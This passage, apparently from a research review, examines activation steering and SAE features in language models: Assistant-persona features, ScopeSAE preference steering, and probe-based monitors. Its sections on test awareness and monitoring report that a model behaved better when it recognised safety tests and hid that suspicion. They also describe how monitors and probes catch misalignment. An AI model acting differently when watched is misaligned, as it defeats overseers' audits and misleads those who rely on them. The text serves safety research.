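The researchers wrote 12 test prompts and generated 72 steered replies for each feature. Another language model judged the replies and was 92% accurate in a human check. The replies were divided into six groups of 12 by type of prompt and direction of steering, and a feature passed if steering affected at least 10 replies in at least two groups. Surprisingly, 86 of 150 random directions passed, including 72% of those at layer 9. However, their effects were mostly inconsistent across groups, and none brought out the Assistant.

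None of the random directions that passed brought out the Assistant, which is reasonably informative. If they had done so as often as the real features at the same layers, we would expect three or four cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%. The control is stronger evidence for the claim about the 15 features as a group than for the label of any one of them.

Danilov and colleagues chose large pushes, up to twice a feature's peak, to make the effects easy to judge. They also tried pushes of a quarter or half of an average peak on 11 of the features that make text literary when amplified and bring back the Assistant when suppressed. For these, they measured activations instead of replies. They computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between neutral prompts with and without an instruction to play a persona. Steering with each of the 11 features moved the model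 further along this direction than random SAE features at the same angle to it would have.

This partly tests steering against a real change in the input, because the persona instruction defines the direction of the movement. But the researchers scaled the results by the spread among random features, so the results don't show what fraction of the instruction's effect steering reproduced. The activations can also move without the reply changing in the same way.

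Steering might be useful when users are in distress. Two features at layer 9 were almost always active in stories and usually active for personas, but were active in only 7.7% and 4.3% of the Assistant's samples. The second was active in 23% of the Assistant's samples when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. In some of these cases, Gemma answered theatrically and wrote stage directions. Subtracting the feature moved Gemma's manner back towards the default. Before using such an edit, a developer would have to check that the calmer replies were also more helpful and that the model could still write stories when asked.

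The effects depended a good deal on context. Most of the features for the Assistant's habits changed personas but not characters in stories. The layer-9 features that made the model comment on its role worked mid-conversation only if steering covered part of the user's message, so they would have failed a test that steered only the model's reply.

### Helpful and harmful preferences

An ordinary SAE learns from one layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, instead choose a layer for each token, according to how much that layer's activation h contributes to the next prediction:

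score = h · (gradient of the log-probability of the next token)

This score is the intervention attribution for deleting the whole activation, with its sign reversed. The researchers put the layers' scores on a common scale, select the layer with the highest score, and train a single SAE on the selected activations, so that it learns features from places where the activation affects the output.

The researchers tested the features in Llama 3.2 1B, using a public set of paired replies, one of which people had preferred. They called a feature helpful if it was more active on the preferred replies and harmful if it was more active on the rejected ones. They then amplified or suppressed each feature while the model answered 50 prompts, and GPT-4o chose between each steered reply and the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the steered reply won.

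| Edit | Expected result | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify a helpful feature | above 50 | 62.5 | 46 | 26 | 44 | 38 |
| Suppress a helpful feature | below 50 | 35.0 | 50 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| Amplify a harmful feature | below 50 | 35.7 | 36 | 50 | 52 | 38 |
| Suppress a harmful feature | above 50 | 62.9 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 46 |

ScopeSAE is the only SAE whose results are all in the expected direction. With the other SAEs, GPT-4o almost never preferred the steered reply more than half the time, as one would expect if their edits mostly damaged the text. Such damage cannot explain the two ScopeSAE results above 60%.

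The individual figures are imprecise. With 50 comparisons, steered replies that were no better or worse than the originals would usually win between 36% and 64% of the time. ScopeSAE's four results lie close to those limits, though all four together are much harder to attribute to chance. The number of comparisons is also unclear, because no whole number out of 50 gives 62.5%. Zeng and colleagues may have averaged over several features or left out some comparisons.

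GPT-4o judged which reply was better overall, so a steered reply could win by being clearer even if it was just as harmful. The comparison between SAEs also has a problem, because it used the same nominal strength for all of them, and McKenzie and colleagues found that a common strength can make good features look useless.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how side effects changed when they doubled the steering strength. They divided the steered model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by the original model's. Doubling the strength multiplied this ratio by 1.60 for ScopeSAE, 1.67 for the ReLU and Gated SAEs, 1.98 for RouteSAE and 4.34 for TopK. ScopeSAE's side effects grew most slowly, but only by a small margin over the ReLU and Gated SAEs. These growth rates don't show how large the side effects were at the original strength.

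### Awareness of being tested

A safety test can give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe this problem in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

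The team used steering here as a measurement tool and did not intend to release the edited model, so it mattered little if the edit made the model worse at ordinary work. A much more serious concern was that the edit could cause misbehaviour in some other way, for example by weakening the model's safety training. The 8% would then be partly a result of the edit itself.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness, so a model with no suspicion at all might have misbehaved more often. If the edit did other damage, an unedited model might misbehave less. Testing random vectors of the same length would help to estimate that damage. A better check would be to rewrite the tests until the unedited model no longer suspected them, then compare its behaviour with the edited model's. If both methods gave about 8%, the figure would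 be much more convincing.

Developers can also detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

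Auditors can use a reading of this kind to decide which results to distrust, but not to learn what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test. They would have to edit the representation or make the test more convincing to find that out.

### Monitors and control targets

A monitor and a control target need different properties. A monitor has to separate good behaviour from bad, and keep doing so when users, subjects and model versions change. The variable it tracks doesn't have to cause the behaviour, as long as the correlation holds.

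A control target should be judged by the effect of editing it, and the variable's natural activity can be a poor guide to that effect. One of Danilov and colleagues' features was active only when the model was about to start a story, yet amplifying it brought out the Assistant. A monitor that treated its activity as a sign of the Assistant would be wrong every time. Another feature made the model comfort the user, but it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four personas, so its activity alone couldn't be used to tell who was speaking.

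Individual neurons show the same difference between steering and detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but as detectors of harmful text they usually did worse than trained classifiers, although better than keyword search. A neuron's activity depends on its input weights, while its effect when active depends on the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, so it need not be equally good at both.

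Monitors also must detect rare events. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and only 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. This is acceptable if a more careful check follows, because the probe has reduced the number of replies to review from 100,000 to 1,094. Steering every reply with the same accuracy would be much worse, because each mistake would reach a user.

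*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring OpenAI's internal use of its models, with activation probes as the first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews what happened, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and people who respond.

A variable that predicts bad behaviour without causing it can be used as a monitor, but retraining the model could break the link between them. A variable that the model needs in order to behave badly should be more reliable, provided the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour. Causal tests can therefore help in choosing a monitor, though they aren't strictly necessary.

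A developer who steers a model along a direction needs a different measure to check the result, preferably the model's behaviour. Subtracting a vector for test awareness lowers the projection onto that vector whether or not the model has stopped suspecting a test, so the lower projection is no evidence that the edit worked.

Anthropic's interpretability team currently puts more weight on reading a model's internal representations than on using them to control it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Monitoring is needed more now because newer models do more of their thinking without writing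 it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

Neither application requires steering a model that people are using. Finding the cause of a behaviour requires causal evidence, which steering can supply, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. An investigator can repeat an experiment, inspect each reply and discard an edit that goes wrong, so an edit too unreliable for a product may still be good enough for an investigation.

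The table sets the targets against the tests. A dash marks a test without a clear result.

| Target | Steering changes behaviour | Push of natural size | Random directions | Side effects | Removal | New prompts | Real change in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | In both directions | – | – | Few wrong refusals in one study | Mixed across models | Passed for invented things | – |
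| Judgement of harmfulness | Yes, when added | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malice and sycophancy | In both directions | – | – | Can lower general ability | Passed for sycophancy in Llama 3 | – | – |
| Toxic persona | In both directions | – | Compared only with other SAE features | Up to 10% of replies incoherent | – | Several models, but the same 44 prompts | – |
| Assistant identity | In both directions for some features | Moves activations; replies not tested | Passed as a group | – | Mostly failed in a preliminary check | Passed on 12 prompts | Partial, in activations only |
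| Helpful and harmful preferences | In both directions with ScopeSAE | – | – | Grow slowly with strength | – | Passed on prompts from the same source | – |
| Awareness of being tested | Yes, when subtracted | – | – | – | – | – | – |
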